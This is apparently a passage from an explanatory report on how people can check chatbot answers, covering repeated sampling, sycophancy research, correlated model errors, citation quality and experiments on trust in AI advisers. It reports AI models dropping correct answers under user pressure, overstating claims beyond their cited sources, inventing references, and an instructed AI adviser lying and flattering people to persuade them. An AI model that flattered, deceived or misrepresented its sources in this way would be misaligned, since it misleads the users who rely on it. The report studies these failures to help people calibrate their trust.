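Most of the difference comes from how often the chatbot repeats a wrong answer. If it repeated only 30% of them, a matching answer would be right 93% of the time. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models eight times on each of 1,171 exam questions. When the models reasoned before answering, two wrong answers to the same question matched 74–77% of the time on multiple-choice tests and 19–59% of the time on mathematics with open answers. These figures leave out pairs in which a second run corrected the first, so assuming that 70% of wrong answers are repeated is fairly pessimistic, though more realistic for multiple choice than for open questions.

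The same models made fewer errors with reasoning switched on than with it off, but their wrong answers matched more often on every test.

Asking more times helps little if the model almost always repeats the same mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 members of a graduate computing course, who asked models difficult four-option science questions 50 times each. With GPT-4.1, at least 80% of the answers agreed in about three quarters of cases. The most common answer was right in only 52% of those cases, compared with 48% overall. Strong agreement was more useful for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a smaller test with ten runs per question, where the most common answer was right 80% of the time when agreement was strong, compared with 63% overall. The questions were much harder than most of what people ask, and the answer key may have been wrong for a few of them.

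### Finding invented claims by asking many times

Researchers have built automatic error detectors that ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers. According to *HalluScan* (2026), answers based on fact should agree from run to run, while invented content should vary. For example, a model that has learned someone's birthday will keep giving the same date, whereas one that is guessing may give several. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes an early detector of this kind, SelfCheckGPT, and later methods that also reword the question or ask another model.

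Comparing the exact words would raise many false alarms, because a model can state the same fact in different ways. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers with the same meaning, as *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains. It then measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

If ten runs all give the same birthday, the entropy is 0. If they give five different dates, each twice, it is about 2.3. *Decoding Memories* (2025) notes that both methods take a lot of computation because the model has to answer each question several times.

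Semantic entropy works well on errors that vary between runs but poorly on errors that the model repeats. Tan, Sun and colleagues tested it on trivia and science questions with four fairly small models in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). Its discrimination scores, where 0.5 is no better than chance, were 0.82–0.92 for the errors that varied and 0.36–0.54 for errors that the model repeated in all 15 extra runs.

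The scores are low partly by definition, since a method that looks for variation can't find an error that never varies. More worryingly, varying errors became much rarer in larger models, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If this also holds for today's leading models, asking again will expose a smaller share of their errors, even though they make fewer errors overall. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found a similar problem in small models, where over 68% of one class of confident errors persisted across ten runs.

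Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) conclude in *Rethinking Hallucinations* that such detectors measure consistency, not correctness. When they reordered the options in a question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, one version of Llama 3 kept changing its answer, while another always chose tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy. Asking again would expose the first model's uncertainty but make the second model's dangerous answer look more reliable.

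Whether a model's errors are mostly consistent or inconsistent depends on the questions. Models in the study scored similarly on this medical test and on TruthfulQA, which is largely about popular misconceptions. But their errors were mostly inconsistent on the medical test and mostly consistent on TruthfulQA. Asking again is therefore probably more useful for an obscure detail than for something many people wrongly believe.

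### What happens after "Are you sure?"

Challenging an answer in the same chat can make a model correct a mistake or abandon a right answer. Early experiments mostly found the latter. In one of them, models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17% on average, according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026).

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both effects in four small open models. After each multiple-choice answer, the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model was then either free to reply at length or limited to 96 tokens, roughly 70 words. The table shows the results for two of the models on general exam questions.

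| Model and reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, short | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, full | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, short | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, full | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |

When the models could work through the question again, they corrected many more of their mistakes. Across all the tests with full replies, they abandoned 4–20% of their right answers and corrected 34–50% of their wrong ones.

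Whether the challenge helps overall also depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. If *a* is its accuracy before the challenge, *k* the share of right answers it abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers it corrects, a challenge raises accuracy when

*a* < *c* ÷ (*c* + *k*)

For Qwen3-8B with full replies, the break-even accuracy is about 77%. A chatbot that was right 80% of the time and reacted the same way would lose about 10 right answers per 100 questions and correct about 9 wrong ones. When it switched answers, its first answer would have been right about half the time. When it kept its first answer, that answer would be right at least 86% of the time, compared with 84% for a matching answer in a fresh chat.

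Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, got a much worse result with short factual answers. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. When the user replied that they thought the answer was wrong, the model abandoned 71 of its right answers and corrected only 12 of the 81 wrong ones. When the user instead asked it to answer again and change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong, it abandoned five right answers and corrected none. The model had little room to reason, which may explain why it corrected so few answers, but not why it abandoned so many more right ones than the models Lee tested. The open-ended questions and different wording may also have affected the results.

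Asking again in a fresh chat corrected none of the 81 errors either, but this is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots. Tran set the model to always choose the most likely next word, so it was almost certain to repeat its answers.

The wording of a challenge can greatly affect whether a chatbot changes its answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested 11 challenges and found that models changed their answers more often when the user was more aggressive. Suggesting an answer is especially risky. In Tran's study, the model abandoned 77 of its 119 correct answers when the user stated a plausible wrong one, and corrected 57 of its 81 errors when the user stated the correct answer. It tended to follow the suggestion whether it was right or wrong, so a user who writes "Isn't it 1974?" learns little when the chatbot agrees.

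Whether a model changes its answer when questioned is some evidence of how firmly it held that answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that after "Are you sure?", released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held loosely, but also 6–52% of the fifth they had held most firmly, depending on the model. Except for those from the early experiments, the percentages here come from open models, mostly small ones, and may not apply to the leading chatbots.

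### Can a chatbot explain its earlier answer?

A user may ask "Why did you say that?" instead of challenging the answer. The model can reread the conversation, but its explanation is new text, not a record of how it produced the answer. It can write a plausible argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

In one of their Scrum questions, Vilar and colleagues asked three models whether the Product Owner, who manages a team's list of planned work, is the main person responsible for engaging stakeholders. All three answered yes, although the official guide gives this responsibility to the whole team. Even when asked to base their answers on the guide, the models answered that the Product Owner must be mainly responsible because he or she manages the list. They gave these reasons along with their answers, so the example doesn't directly test whether a model can explain an answer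 afterwards. But it shows that a reasonable-sounding explanation is weak evidence that an answer is right.

A model's stated confidence can be equally uninformative. Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B how confident it was in its first answers and measured how well these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.56, barely better than chance, while a measure based on the probabilities of the words in its answers scored 0.85. The model's stated confidence also fell by about ten percentage points on average when the user told it that its answer was correct. Other models didn't show the same consistent fall, so it may be specific to this model.

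An explanation can still be useful if it contains something the user can check, such as a calculation or the name of a law. But the user has to check it, because a persuasive argument alone doesn't make the answer more likely to be right.

### Do different chatbots make the same mistakes?

Asking a different chatbot is a better test than asking the same one again if the second chatbot is less likely to repeat the first one's errors. In the experiment described earlier, people who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but that was only a correlation. But direct comparisons of models show that their errors overlap far more than chance would predict.

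*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first set (33% expected by chance) and 42% on the second (13% expected by chance). More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In Ding's small comparison, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models also tended to share errors. When GPT-4.1 and one of the Claude models were both wrong, they chose the same option in 50–71% of cases.

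Models can share errors because they learn from similar text. Vilar and colleagues suggest this happened with the Product Owner question, since many blogs and older courses describe the Product Owner as the main contact for stakeholders.

Open questions leave more room for models to differ. Tan and colleagues found that when one model repeated the same error on a question in every run, a larger model from another company consistently made that error only 9.6% of the time. The 60% found by Kim and colleagues is compatible with this, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong and that had just three wrong options. A different chatbot can therefore expose some errors that the first one would repeat in a new chat.

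The benefit depends on how often both chatbots are wrong together. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are their error rates and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured a correlation of 0.80 between runs of one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. The table applies these figures to chatbots that are right 80% of the time. It assumes that two wrong answers from the same model match 75% of the time, roughly as Althoubi found for multiple choice, and that two from different models match 60% of the time, as Kim and colleagues found in the first set they studied. Because the figures come from different tests, the results are only rough estimates.

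| Second answer comes from | Both answers wrong | Chance that a matching answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot with independent errors | 4% | 99% (if wrong answers match one time in ten) |
| The same chatbot | 17% | 86% |
| A different chatbot | 11% | 92% |

The second chatbot's accuracy may matter more than who made it. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how often two open models accept the same false claim. One comparison used readings of the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. Choosing models from different families there lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models, that share didn't fall at all.

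The formula helps explain why. In the example with two different chatbots, the chance that both are wrong is 10.7%. Reducing the correlation by 0.1 would lower that chance to 9.1%. Keeping the correlation the same but replacing the second chatbot with one that is right 90% of the time would lower it to 7.0%.

Asking many more models has limited value when they tend to get the same questions wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculated that a panel of nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. Chen found that for 5.2% of a set of open mathematics questions, all 67 models in a pool, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were wrong, though they didn't necessarily give the same answer.

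Near-unanimous agreement on one answer may still be strong evidence for it. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven exam questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer that the answer key marked wrong. On six of those questions, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. But few people will ask 37 chatbots, and seven questions out of more than 12,000 are too few to support a general rule.

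### What disagreement tells a user

Disagreement usually changes the chance that the first answer is right more than agreement does. In the example with 1,000 questions, the second run gave a different answer 100 times, and the first answer was wrong in 60 of those cases. Disagreement lowered the chance that the first answer was right from 80% to 40%, while agreement raised it only to 84%. Disagreement had the larger effect because wrong answers were six times as likely as right ones to change (30% against 5%), while right answers were only about 1.4 times as likely as wrong ones to be repeated (95% against 70%).

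A second run would find only 60 of the 200 errors, but if it takes fifteen seconds and the user's time is worth £15 an hour, it costs only about 6p. By the earlier rule, it is worth doing if a wrong answer would cost more than about £1. In practice the threshold is somewhat higher, because the user must also spend time resolving disagreements, including the 40 in which the first answer was right.

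A disagreement doesn't show which answer to believe. If two different chatbots are each right 80% of the time, then under the assumptions in the last table, each is right in about 41% of their disagreements, and both are wrong in the remaining 19%. A user who chooses the more confident or detailed answer still doesn't know whether to trust it.

Some disagreements aren't errors, because a question that asks for examples or recommendations can have several valid answers. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked three services for three folk sports from Karnataka, a state in India. ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first every time, while Perplexity named the same three other sports in every run. Two different dates for the same event are a clearer warning, because at least one must be wrong.

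If a chatbot repeats its answer, or another chatbot agrees, that is only limited evidence that the answer is right. A model can repeat a mistake as consistently as a fact, and another model may have learned the same mistake. Agreement mainly makes it less likely that the first answer was a random guess. It does little to rule out an outdated rule or a popular misconception, which the user can detect only with evidence from outside the chatbots.

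## Do sources and links let people check an answer?

A link can expose a mistake that several chatbots share, because it leads to a page the chatbot didn't write. But an answer can sound well sourced and still give the reader nothing to check. For example, "Official guidance says applications for the grant close on Friday" doesn't identify a document the reader could open. A link gives an address, but the chatbot may have invented it or the page may have disappeared. Even a working link may lead to a page about last year's grant. The page supports the answer only if it gives Friday as the deadline for this year's grant.

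### Naming an authority without a link

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for both kinds of sourcing in two public collections of real conversations. ShareChat contains conversations people had shared online, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to release them. The paper's main analysis covers 368,644 answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and drew a relevant reply from the user.

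In 31.9% of these answers, the chatbot invoked research, experts, reports or some other authority. Only 1.33% contained an explicit web address, or 1.46% when hyperlinks and stored source lists are also counted. Invoking an authority and providing a link were almost unrelated (correlation 0.03), so a reader who sees "experts say" has little reason to expect a link.

Neither percentage is exact. In a small manual check, only about two thirds of the answers that the researchers' program flagged actually invoked an authority. That would lower the 31.9% to about 21%, though the program may also have missed some. The 1.33% probably understates how often people saw a link, because the released records don't include everything that appeared on the screen.

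Biswas and Lin checked how much was missing from the records of Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. These records have separate fields for sources. About 10.3% of Perplexity's answers contained wording that looked like a citation, and 39.8% of those had neither a link nor a source in the record. Perplexity may have shown a source that the record left out, or it may have shown none. The ChatGPT and Gemini records have no comparable fields, so they provide even less evidence of what users saw.

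Answers written from a web search usually contain links. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested four AI search engines with 712 queries about politics, health and the environment. Few of the 2,848 answers had no citations, and the rest averaged nine each. But chatbots answer most requests without searching the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Depending on the service, the chatbot searched the web in only about 3–6% of exchanges. That share has been rising, and many of the other exchanges, such as requests to rewrite an email, probably needed no source.

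### What a transcript can't show

In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, users visibly questioned 28.7% of the answers. The researchers called it checking when a user asked for a source or asked whether the chatbot was sure, and challenging when a user disputed the answer or offered a correction. Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned about 71% or more of the answers.

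The 28.7% figure counts challenges that appear in the transcripts, so the true rate of checking could be higher or lower. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" counts as a challenger but has only consulted the same chatbot again. Someone who confirms the answer in another tab and carries on with the conversation looks the same as someone who believed it straight away. A person who finds a mistake elsewhere and returns with a correction is counted, although the transcript doesn't show the search. A person who finds a mistake and leaves without replying isn't in the data.

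Users questioned answers with web addresses more often than answers without them. The ratio of checking to accepting was about 1.7 times as high for answers with web addresses, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was about 1.9 times as high. Perhaps a link gives people something specific to question. But chatbots may also supply links more often when the topic is disputed or the user is already sceptical.

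### How often do people open the sources?

Records of clicks are better evidence, but they come from very different settings. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students use nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first studied 16 people who talked through their reasoning as they used ChatGPT, then ran an online experiment with 308 people.

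| Setting | How often people opened a source |
|---|---|
| Google searches with an AI summary, Pew Research Center | 1% of visits |
| Students judging chatbot answers, Ouyang and Narechania | About 12% at most, with ChatGPT |
| Online experiment, Kim and colleagues | 26% of answers with links |
| People thinking aloud, Kim and colleagues | 64% |

People opened sources most often when they had to explain what they were doing, and least often when they were just browsing. The 1% figure is therefore probably the best guide to everyday behaviour with search summaries, but it may be too low for chatbots because many people who search Google want only a quick fact. Pew Research Center also collected at most three links from each summary, so it missed clicks on any others.

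Google users also clicked ordinary results less often when a summary appeared (in 8% of visits, compared with 15% without one), and they ended their browsing session more often (26% compared with 16%). Google tends to show summaries for longer searches and questions, which could explain part of the difference. But *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found the same pattern even after accounting for key features of the searches.

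The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study rarely opened a source, even though their task was to judge whether the answers were accurate. They hovered over references more often than they clicked them, up to about 22% of the time, perhaps because a preview was enough. They still rated their satisfaction with most of the systems above 4 out of 5. The study had only 12 students and used systems from mid-2025, so the exact percentages matter less than the general pattern.

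People reported much more checking than this in the surveys by Ryser and colleagues and by Warren and colleagues. They may verify answers without opening the links, but a large share of ChatGPT users told Ryser and colleagues that they always verify, which is hard to reconcile with click rates of 1% or even 12%.

Even researchers often don't check references. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers for *GHOSTCITE* and received 94 valid responses. Of the respondents who wrote papers, 41.5% admitted copying ready-made reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of those who reviewed papers said they didn't check references thoroughly. Checking can also be slow. Sixteen people needed about a month to review the 2,530 suspicious references that the team's program flagged in published papers.

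### Do links help people reject wrong answers?

The experiment by Kim and colleagues shows what good links can do. Each participant answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta gave the right answer to half of them. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

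| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 33% |
| An explanation | 83% | 22% |
| Three links | 68% | 27% |
| An explanation and three links | 77% | 20% |

Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. With links alone, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. They still accepted 68% of the wrong answers, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own.

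Whether links work better with or without an explanation depends on how often the chatbot is right. In the experiment, it was right half the time, and people reached the right answer most often with links alone (53%). If it were right 90% of the time and people reacted the same way, they would do best with both an explanation and links (74%, compared with 69% for links alone). Links alone work best only when the chatbot is right less than about 57% of the time.

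Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one every time links were available. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't open them and 20% for those who saw none. The participants chose whether to click, so those who did may also have been more careful in other ways.

People who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. The researchers described the pages as real, relevant and mostly accurate. But to produce a wrong answer with links, they had asked Perplexity why that answer was correct, so its search may have favoured pages that seemed to fit the answer and made errors harder to notice. Some participants may also have glanced at a page without finding the relevant passage.

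People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanations contradicted themselves (70% of the time, compared with 83% for consistent explanations). One wrong answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share roughly half. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, and each belonged to a different question, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference. A reader can catch such an error without leaving the chat, but only if the chatbot includes the figures that reveal it.

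### Do the cited pages support the claims?

Links in ordinary chatbot answers are less dependable than those in the experiment, although most lead to real pages. Amani and colleagues found that chatbots with web search invented only 1–2% of the addresses they cited. Models that write references from memory invent far more. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for computer science references, the share that was invented ranged from 14% to 95% across models.

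Even when a cited page exists, it often doesn't support the sentence it follows. Amani and colleagues split chatbot answers into single claims and used language models to judge whether each page supported them. People agreed with 93% of a sample of these judgements. The citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30–46% of cases, depending on the service and on whether the answers came from real chats or from test questions sent through the APIs. Some other claims were supported by a page cited elsewhere in the answer, and a further 14–53% by a page that the search had found but the chatbot never cited.

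For at least 15–20% of claims, none of the cited pages supported the claim. Those claims could still be true, because the model may have learned them in training, but they were rated lower for factual accuracy. ChatGPT's unsupported claims averaged 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation beside them. Cited pages also change, so some may have supported a claim when the chatbot retrieved them.

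A reader who opens the link nearest a claim will often not find the claim there, even when another page from the chatbot's search supports it. This makes a failed check hard to interpret. The reader may reject a correct answer because the chatbot attached the wrong link, or get used to mismatches and stop treating them as a warning.

A page can also support only a weaker version of the claim that cites it. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this "smoothing". One report they examined stated that a training method "fundamentally resolves" a problem with uneven data, while its sources showed that the method only reduces the problem. Someone who opened one of the links could easily find an encouraging result and think the claim was supported.

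To measure smoothing, the researchers took the main conclusions from long reports by seven AI systems. They had one language model search the cited documents for supporting evidence and another search for exceptions and contrary findings. A judge model then scored each conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The table shows the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more, meaning they were materially stronger than their evidence. Each range covers four sets of research questions.

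| System | Conclusions materially stronger than the evidence |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

The true rates may be lower. Of the conclusions that the judge model scored 3 or more, a human annotator scored only 62% that high, though two human annotators also disagreed with each other fairly often. The questions called for long reports that combined many sources, and a short factual answer leaves less room for this kind of exaggeration.

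One cause is that the systems rarely open the pages they cite. On one set of questions, Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Otherwise, Luna worked mostly from search excerpts of typically about 585 characters, which may leave out a study's limitations. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Giving them only the documents or only the instructions helped much less.

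### Showing the evidence beside the claim

A reader who follows a link usually has to search a whole page for one fact. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that AI research tools should connect every key claim to its specific evidence, make contradictions visible and make checking easy. A reader could then compare a claim with its evidence without reading the whole document.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built and tested *PaperTrail*, a tool of this kind for scientific papers. It splits the chatbot's answer and the papers into separate claims, then matches them. Clicking a claim in the answer highlights the matching claim and evidence in a paper. The tool also marks claims in the answer that it can't match and shows claims from the papers that the answer left out. Omissions are especially hard to find by following links, because the answer has no sentence to check.

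The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, who edited two AI-written texts about missions to Mars. Each person used PaperTrail for one text and a simpler display for the other. In the simpler display, they could also click a highlighted sentence to see its source passage, so the experiment tested what matching individual claims adds to showing the passages.

| Measure | Simpler display | PaperTrail |
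|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Share of the AI's text kept | 73% | 75% |

People trusted the model less with PaperTrail and found the tool harder to use, and both differences were statistically significant. But they kept about as much of the AI's text as before. Some participants blamed the slow system and the suggested limit of about 20 minutes per task. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others complained that the display was too cluttered for a laptop.

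Trust changed while reliance stayed the same, but this result doesn't show whether PaperTrail failed to prevent errors. The researchers measured how much people edited, not whether they corrected the right sentences. Someone who checked a true claim and left it alone would count as relying on the AI as much as someone who never checked. PaperTrail's method for extracting claims was also imperfect, finding 62% and 88% of the reference claims in tests on two existing datasets.

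Another approach is to encourage people to use ordinary links more. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) had 57 people search for health information with one of two chatbot characters that differed in warmth and formality. The results suggest that a chatbot's character can influence how often people use source pages, but its effect on checking also depended on people's health literacy, so the same character may not encourage everyone to check.

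### Are links useful if few people open them?

A reasonable worry is that links mainly make answers look reliable. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people rated wrong answers as better justified when they had links, and were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. Some said links made an answer more credible simply by being there. Biswas and Lin cite earlier research in which citations increased trust even when they supported the answer poorly.

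Whether links reduce over-reliance overall depends on how many people open them. Suppose opening a link makes a person 15 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer. If a quarter of people open one, the benefit is cancelled if everyone else becomes 5 points more likely to accept the answer. If only 1% open one, an increase of about 0.15 points among the others is enough.

In the experiment, links didn't have this harmful effect on what people accepted. Even people who saw links and opened none were slightly better at rejecting wrong answers than people who saw no links. But the participants had good sources and a chatbot that was wrong half the time. When the citations are weaker and the answer is probably right, people may be more inclined to take the links as proof. No study here measures that effect in everyday use, so it is uncertain whether links help or harm people who never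 click them, on balance.

The case for links is much stronger for people willing to click them. Participants who opened a source spent about a minute longer on the question, which costs roughly 26p at £15 an hour. They accepted about a fifth fewer wrong answers than people who saw no links. If that whole difference came from reading the source, and an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, opening a link is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about £26. A reader who finds the exact passage and checks its date and conditions should catch more errors, which would make checking worthwhile at lower stakes.

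## Can people learn from experience how reliable a chatbot is?

Someone who can't check every answer might still learn over many conversations how often a chatbot is right. The surest way is to get ground-truth feedback, which means finding out from a source other than the chatbot whether its answers were correct. Without that feedback, a person has to judge from indirect signs, such as whether the chatbot contradicts itself or something the person already knows.

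*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well people learn an adviser's reliability with and without feedback.

### How the experiments worked

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. Each question had two options, and people often choose the wrong one. For example, one question asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forwards. (It moves forwards.)

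Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in a chat window. The advisor was a language model in the first three experiments, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. It agreed with the participant's answer in two of those four. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

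Some people would switch even if nothing had persuaded them, because they had only guessed the first time. If *c* is a person's confidence in their first answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, Jones and colleagues put the chance of such a switch at

(1 − *c*) ÷ 2

A person with no confidence would choose at random and so switch answers half the time. At 20% confidence the chance of switching is 40%, and at 95% it is 2.5%. This baseline is calculated because the experiments had no group that answered again without advice.

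The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Chance baseline | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback | 40% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback | about 39% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: conversation, feedback | about 3% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: conversation, no feedback | about 3% | 38% | – | 48% |
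| 3: bare hint, feedback | about 3% | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: bare hint, no feedback | about 3% | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI adviser, feedback | about 5% | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: human adviser, feedback | about 5% | 51% | 45% | – |

### When people learn the right answer each time

In the first experiment, 123 undergraduates saw the correct answer after every conversation. The last question was one they had been unsure about, and the adviser was right for roughly half of them, regardless of its earlier record. If the adviser had always been right before, 95% switched answers, compared with 61% if it had always been wrong. The difference was statistically significant, so people learned from the feedback.

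Participants learned less than they could have. When a question has only two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because the other option must be correct. A participant who had learned fully from four wrong answers in a row would have rejected the fifth, yet 61% accepted it. The same group rated their likelihood of following this adviser in real life at an average of 2.5 out of 7, so many of them had just followed advice from a source they said they were unlikely to follow.

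They also couldn't tell why the adviser had been wrong. They rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception about equally likely, although the researchers had told the adviser to argue for wrong answers. The difference matters for what people should do next, since a source that makes honest mistakes about physics may still be dependable on other subjects.

### When nobody tells them

The second experiment, with 128 undergraduates, was the same except that nobody learned the correct answers. This time the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The adviser persuaded 90% of people after giving four right answers and 89% after giving four wrong ones.

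Participants had resisted some of the adviser's errors. When it disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they gave in 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. They had felt sure about those questions, and a false argument is harder to accept when it contradicts something you know. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that people who were 90% confident in their own answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept an AI's argument when it was true than when it was false. For people who were 50% confident, the difference was about one point.

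Participants resisted the false arguments but did not become more suspicious of the adviser by the last question. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. This is discouraging for everyday use, because people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know well.

### A conversation or a bare hint

The first two experiments took place at different times, so differences between the groups of students might have affected the comparison. The third experiment therefore randomly assigned 420 undergraduates to receive feedback or not. It also made persuasion harder by ending with the question that each participant had been most confident about (95% on average) and had answered correctly. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so everyone who switched gave up a correct one.

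Among those who had conversations and feedback, 67% switched if the adviser had always been right before and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper's abstract lists all four percentages without a label, but they come only from the conversations in this experiment.

About half of the participants had no conversation and saw only the line "The correct answer is" followed by the adviser's choice. Of these, 17% switched, compared with 42% of those who had conversations, so the model's arguments added a lot of influence. Feedback still had a similar effect, since 25% followed a hint from an adviser that had always been right and 6% followed one from an adviser that had always been wrong. People may therefore learn whether an adviser's answers are worth following from its track record, without needing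 to build any rapport with it.

The 67% also shows that people can learn from a track record how often an adviser is right (calibration), but not how to recognise its first wrong answer (discrimination). Whenever the adviser had disagreed with these participants before, the feedback had proved it right, so they had good reason to expect it to be right again. That well-founded trust made its first error more persuasive.

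### AI and human advisers

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited 386 US adults online. Some received advice from GPT-5 and others from another participant, and everyone who received advice got feedback. Before the last question, the adviser had been right either every time or half the time. On the last question, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

A perfect record helped the AI much more than it helped the humans. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people after four right answers and 55% after a mixed record. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, which is not a reliable difference. A general preference for machines probably doesn't explain this, because people who had talked to a human did no better than chance at identifying their adviser as human.

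The quality of the explanations is a more likely reason. Human advisers often had to defend answers they didn't understand. Even when they argued for a right answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One wrote that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Feedback that an adviser was right may do little for the adviser's reputation if the reasons it gave were poor.

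According to the abstract, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. These figures come from the fourth experiment, but they cover all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with the person from the start. On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed, the overall rates were about 71% for AI advisers and 48% for human advisers.

People relied heavily on the AI before it had any record. When GPT-5 disagreed with them in the first conversation, 83% switched to its answer. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these systems starts high and that feedback lowers it more than it raises it. There was some sign of a gain in one exploratory comparison, where four right answers raised GPT-5's success from 74% to 90%, but the rise was no longer clearly significant when the researchers used a different starting point.

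### How far do these results apply to ordinary chatbots?

The researchers told the AI to persuade people as effectively as it could, allowed it to lie and told it never to change its position. An ordinary chatbot makes most of its errors without such instructions and may back down when a user objects, so its errors could be less persuasive than those in the study.

The model matters as well. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of comparable conversations, and GPT-5 did so in 8%. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, though Jones and colleagues can't show that it caused the persuasion.

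All the evidence on learning without feedback comes from undergraduates at one US university. They earned nothing for correct answers and had only five short conversations. People with more at stake, or with months of experience, might learn more. But a chatbot that is wrong one time in twenty should be much harder to detect than an adviser that is wrong every time.

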